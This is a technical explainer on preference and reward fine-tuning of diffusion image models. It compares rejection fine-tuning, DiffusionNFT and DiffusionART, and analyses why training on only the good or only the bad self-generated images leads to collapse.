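This stability doesn't help it suppress losers, and the winner-only step in the example also makes the loser more likely. Diffusion-SDPO has the same weakness when its limit is strict, as it was on Stable Diffusion 1.5. That may be acceptable if the goal is better-looking pictures, but a team that wants to remove something found only in the losers needs the losers' loss to rise while the winners' loss stays low, and should measure both.

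## Does the answer change when the model trains on its own fresh images?

It does. In theory, if a model keeps generating images and training on the best of them, each round builds on the last until almost no bad images remain. But when two teams tried this on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, training only on the good images made the scores collapse.

### Rejection fine-tuning

Rejection fine-tuning is the repeated version of SFT_Chosen. In each round, the image model generates several images per prompt, a scoring model rates them, and the image model trains on the well-rated ones with the ordinary denoising loss. The next round starts from the updated image model. A scoring model is needed because people can't label thousands of new images every round.

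Fresh images solve one problem with Pick-a-Pic, because a strong base model now learns from its own images instead of those of weaker generators. In the running example, where the model makes bad images 40% of the time, training on winners with perfect labels cuts the rate to 16%. A second round, with pairs drawn from the improved model, cuts it to 2.6%, and a third to less than 0.1%. If the labels are right only 90% of the time, the rate falls more slowly, to 20.8%, 7.6% and 2.0%. Over repeated rounds, any accuracy above 50% drives the rate towards zero, as long as the labelling mistakes are random.

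A scoring model's mistakes are systematic, though. Suppose it picks the brighter of two equally good images 60% of the time, and half of the image model's outputs are bright at first. If the image model retrains on those picks, 55% of its outputs are bright after one round and 89% after ten. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* lists amplified bias as the main risk in the setting that Ferbach and colleagues studied. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) gives an example with CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. A model repeatedly retrained on a curated selection of its own images produced more and more airplanes, the class the researchers had made the most preferred. Mixing in real images pulled the output back towards the real distribution.

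Winners alone can even reach the same target as a preference objective. *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (2025) restates a known result about keeping each generated image with probability

$$\exp\left(\frac{r(x) - r_{\max}}{\beta}\right)$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the highest possible reward. The images that survive follow exactly the distribution that maximises reward with a penalty of $\beta$ for leaving the starting model. In the running example at $\beta = 1$, the team would keep every good image and one bad image in nine, so 6.9% of the training images would be bad, the same as DPO's ideal optimum.

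This method wastes almost every image if $\beta$ is small or if a few rare images have a much higher reward than the rest. Teams usually keep a fixed share instead, such as the best image out of $N$. The same paper proves that this also maximises a reward with a penalty, although the reward has a different shape from the original.

### DiffusionNFT adds the bad images back

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DiffusionNFT*, start from rejection fine-tuning and put the rejected images back into the loss. Their model predicts a velocity, whose training target $u$ is the direction between an image and the noise added to it. They convert each image's raw score $R$ into a number between 0 and 1:

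$$r = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{R - \bar R}{Z},\, -1,\, 1\right)$$

Here $\bar R$ is the average score for that prompt and $Z$ sets the scale, so an image with an average score gets $r = 0.5$. The method treats $r$ as the probability that the image is good. Sorting the images at random with these probabilities would give a positive set and a negative set.

Let $v^+$ and $v^-$ be the ideal velocities for the two sets, and $v^{\text{old}}$ the velocity of the model that made the images. Every image belongs to one of the two sets, so $v^{\text{old}}$ is a weighted average of $v^+$ and $v^-$. The weight $\alpha$ on $v^+$ is the chance that a given noisy image came from the positive set. Rearranging that average gives the paper's first theorem:

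$$\Delta = \alpha\,(v^+ - v^{\text{old}}) = (1-\alpha)\,(v^{\text{old}} - v^-)$$

So moving towards the good images and moving away from the bad ones are the same direction.

DiffusionNFT doesn't train separate models for the two sets, as cPGD does. It trains one model $v_\theta$ and builds two velocities from it, on opposite sides of the old one:

$$v_\theta^+ = v^{\text{old}} + \beta\,(v_\theta - v^{\text{old}}), \qquad v_\theta^- = v^{\text{old}} - \beta\,(v_\theta - v^{\text{old}})$$

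The loss fits the first to the good images and the second to the bad ones:

$$L_{\text{NFT}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r\,\lVert v_\theta^+ - u\rVert^2 + (1-r)\,\lVert v_\theta^- - u\rVert^2 \,\right]$$

In this formula $\beta$ sets the size of the step and is unrelated to DPO's penalty. At $\beta = 1$, $v_\theta^+$ is the model's own velocity, so the first term is rejection fine-tuning with each image weighted by its score. The second term trains a mirrored version of the model to fit bad images, which pushes the model itself away from them. Both terms are squared errors, so the model can't lower this loss by increasing an error without limit, as it can with Diffusion-DPO.

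With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the full loss reaches its minimum at $v^{\text{old}} + \frac{2}{\beta}\Delta$. For example, if the velocities are single numbers with $v^+ = 1$, $v^- = -1$ and $\alpha = 0.6$, then $v^{\text{old}}$ is 0.2 and $\Delta$ is 0.48. At $\beta = 1$, training on the positive term alone would move the model to 1, and training on the full loss would move it to 1.16. In theory, the bad images change how far the model moves but not the direction.

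In each round, Zheng and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium (2.5 billion parameters) on 24 images for each of 48 prompts. They left out classifier-free guidance throughout. The table gives their main results.

| Model | GenEval | Text rendering | PickScore | HPS v2.1 | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, no guidance | 0.24 | 0.12 | 20.51 | 0.204 | -0.58 |
| Base model with guidance | 0.63 | 0.59 | 22.34 | 0.279 | 0.85 |
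| DiffusionNFT, GenEval as the only reward | 0.98 | 0.36 | 21.92 | 0.251 | 0.68 |
| DiffusionNFT, five rewards | 0.94 | 0.91 | 23.80 | 0.331 | 1.49 |

DiffusionNFT raised the unguided model's GenEval score from 0.24 to 0.98 within about 1,000 training steps. Flow-GRPO, an earlier reinforcement learning method, reached 0.95 after more than 5,000 steps with guidance. But slightly more than half of DiffusionNFT's gain only brings the unguided model up to the score the base model already gets with guidance. The model trained on GenEval alone also scores below the guided base model on the other four measures. Training on five rewards avoided this and also raised ImageReward, which wasn't one of the five.

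### Removing the bad images

When Zheng and colleagues removed the negative term, the rewards collapsed almost immediately. They conclude that negative examples are essential when a diffusion model learns from its own images. The evidence is weak because they only describe the collapse, without naming the task or plotting the scores.

DiffusionNFT can also collapse with both terms in place. The model that generates the images isn't the newest version but a lagging copy, which after each round moves only part of the way towards the newest weights:

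$$\theta^{\text{old}} \leftarrow \eta\,\theta^{\text{old}} + (1-\eta)\,\theta$$

At $\eta = 0$ the copy is always up to date, and training starts fast but then collapses. Giving more weight to low noise levels also caused a collapse. So the method is fragile in general, and the settings may partly explain the positives-only failure.

Zheng and colleagues note that rejection fine-tuning, by contrast, remains a strong baseline for language models. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) compares it with GRPO, which also learns from below-average answers, on one family of synthetic problems. Training on good answers alone did not break the model, but GRPO led by 10.9 percentage points on one set of prompts. Three rounds of sampling from the current model recovered 3.2 of those points.

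### Why each half fails alone

The theorem makes the collapse puzzling, because if both sets point in the same direction, either the good images or the bad ones should be enough on their own. Wan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DiffusionART*, repeated the test without the lagging copy and plotted the rewards. Training collapsed with either the positive or the negative term alone, but the model learned well with both.

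Their explanation is that the theorem assumes the model's velocity is already ideal for the images it makes. The ideal velocity at a noisy image is the average of $u$ over all the model's own images that could lie behind the noise. The model's actual velocity differs from this by an error

$$e = \mathbb{E}[u \mid x_t] - v^{\text{old}}$$

One likely source of the error $e$ is the sampler, which takes only ten steps in many of these runs and so doesn't follow the velocities exactly. Reinforcement learning can add to the error, because it changes the velocities without ensuring they remain ideal for the new images. The earlier result that a model has nothing to learn from its own typical images holds only if $e$ is zero.

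Let $q$ be the average of $r$ over the images that could lie behind a given noisy image. Let $g$ be the covariance of $r$ and $u$ there, which is the direction that raises the reward. Up to a constant, the two terms push the model's velocity by

$$F_+ = \mathbb{E}\left[r\,(u - v^{\text{old}}) \mid x_t\right] = g + q\,e$$

$$F_- = -\mathbb{E}\left[(1-r)(u - v^{\text{old}}) \mid x_t\right] = g - (1-q)\,e$$

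Adding them gives

$$F_+ + F_- = 2g + (2q - 1)\,e$$

The useful part doubles and the error partly cancels. The table shows this with an invented one-dimensional example where $g = 0.1$ and $e = 0.5$. Without error, the combined push would be 0.20 in every row.

| Average score $q$ | Positive term | Negative term | Both terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.35 | -0.15 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
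| 0.2 | 0.20 | -0.30 | -0.10 |

The cancellation is exact at $q = 0.5$. Used alone, the positive term is mostly error and the negative term pushes in the wrong direction. Measuring scores against the prompt's average keeps $q$ near 0.5 overall, but not for every noisy image. Under heavy noise, good and bad images can't be told apart, so $q$ is close to 0.5. As the noise decreases, $q$ moves towards 0 or 1 and less of the error cancels.

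On this account, bad images show the model what to avoid and also cancel an error that comes from training on its own output.

The algebra explains the negative term's collapse better than the positive term's. The negative term pushes the model away from its ideal velocity, which widens the gap and strengthens the next push. The positive term pulls the model towards the ideal velocity, which should narrow the gap. It could still do harm over many rounds, because each new batch of images comes from the updated model and may carry the sampler's faults into the next round.

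### The anchor to the old model

Cancellation isn't the only thing that keeps DiffusionNFT stable. Let $d = v_\theta - v^{\text{old}}$ be the distance that the model has moved from the lagging copy. Wan and colleagues rewrite the loss as

$$L_{\text{NFT}} = \mathbb{E}\left[-2\beta\,(2r-1)\,\langle d,\, u - v^{\text{old}}\rangle + \beta^2 \lVert d\rVert^2\right] + \text{constant}$$

The last term pulls the model back towards the copy, and the pull grows with the distance $d$ between them. If the copy is always up to date, $d$ is zero at each update, so there is no pull.

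To test this, they let the lagging copy keep generating the images but took it out of the loss. Training still collapsed, so the copy helps as an anchor, not as a source of older images. In another run, they used no lagging copy but split each batch into two updates, so the second could pull back towards the starting point of the first. That run didn't collapse while they watched it, but it learned 15.2 times more slowly.

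Dropping the negative term also weakens this anchor. At $\beta = 1$, the full loss trains the model towards the target

$$(2r-1)\,u + 2(1-r)\,v^{\text{old}}$$

For an average image, with $r = 0.5$, the target is $v^{\text{old}}$, so the model is trained to keep its old prediction. Under the positive term alone, the model is trained to imitate the same image at half weight, and $v^{\text{old}}$ drops out of the loss. The model then spends much of its training copying its own mediocre images, with nothing to keep it close to $v^{\text{old}}$. This may help explain why the positives-only run failed so quickly. Keeping only the best images would avoid some of that copying, but the loss would still do nothing to keep the model close to $v^{\text{old}}$.

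Wan and colleagues' own method, DiffusionART, removes the error instead of cancelling it. For each prompt, it computes one direction, the covariance between the scores and the finished images, and adds it to the model's velocity at the points the sampler visited. With two images, the direction points from the lower-scoring image to the higher-scoring one. On FLUX.1-dev, DiffusionART reached a GenEval score of 0.968 after 500 steps, compared with 0.849 for DiffusionNFT, although the team didn't retune DiffusionNFT for that model.

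The error $e$ can't be the only cause of instability, because DiffusionART removes it from the loss and still became unstable in one setting. With one update per batch, and so no anchor, it learned quickly and then slowly got worse. With two updates, it stayed stable. *Designing Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (2026) points to another cause, the noise in estimates based on a single image. Smoothing those estimates made DiffusionNFT more stable but lowered its scores.

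### Training on good samples without a collapse

If the anchor matters, a method that never pushes the model away from bad images should still train stably when it has one. *Fine-tuning Flow Matching Generative Models with Intermediate Feedback* (2025) describes such a method for Stable Diffusion 3. It weights the model's own images by their estimated value and penalizes the squared difference between the trained model's velocity and a reference model's. Adding the penalty raised the CLIP score from 30.43 to 32.93, ImageReward from 0.91 to 1.20, and the diversity score from 2.49 to 2.77. So negative images aren't the only way to keep this kind of training stable.

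The word "collapse" covers two different failures here. In DiffusionNFT's positives-only run, the reward fell. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the other failure, in which a model trained on its own reward-weighted samples keeps a high reward but ends up producing nearly the same output every time. A team tracking only the reward would miss this second failure. A penalty for moving away from a reference model prevents it too.

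*π-StepNFT* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides a partial counter-example from robot control. It adapts DiffusionNFT to models that generate a robot's movements by denoising. Over five runs, training with the positive term alone improved success slowly and didn't collapse, while success with the negative term alone dropped partway through. Training with both terms worked better than training with either alone.

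This result partly supports the *DiffusionART* account. DiffusionNFT adds fresh noise to the finished output and trains on that, whereas the robot method trains on the denoising steps the sampler took. The model's predictions for those steps are right on average at the start of each round, so the error $e$ shouldn't arise. The positive term should work alone, and it did. The negative term should have worked too, but it didn't, and the account doesn't explain why. In another test, the team kept both terms and let the lagging copy catch up quickly. Training towards the finished output collapsed, while training on the actual steps remained stable. However, robot movements are much simpler than images, and the team trained on plain success or failure instead of a graded score.

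DiffusionNFT itself has spread despite these difficulties. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses its loss with both terms.

### Back to a fixed dataset

The collapse is weak evidence against SFT_Chosen. Its preferred images come from other generators and never change, so the model's faults can't feed back into its training data. As the model gets closer to those images, the loss changes it less. SFT_Chosen has lowered SDXL's scores in some experiments, but modestly.

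Training repeatedly on the same winners also doesn't give the improvement expected from repeated rounds with fresh images. In the running example, more passes bring the model closer to the 16% target but not to 2.6%, because the second step needs new images from the improved model and new labels for them.

The formula for the two forces carries over, but $e$ has a different meaning. On a fixed dataset, $e$ is the difference between the ideal velocity for the whole pool of images and the model's own velocity. Training on winners pushes the model by $g + q\,e$, so it moves towards what people preferred and also towards the pool in general. The pull towards the pool helps a base model that is weaker than the pool and hurts a stronger one, which fits the earlier scores for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL. Subtracting the losers' gradient cancels most of $e$, which removes most of both the benefit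 and the harm.

Rejection fine-tuning also depends on losing images. A team with only Pick-a-Pic's pairs would need a scoring model to rate the fresh images, and PickScore was trained on both the winning and losing images in those pairs. The losing images then affect which pictures the text-to-image model trains on, even though they never enter its loss.
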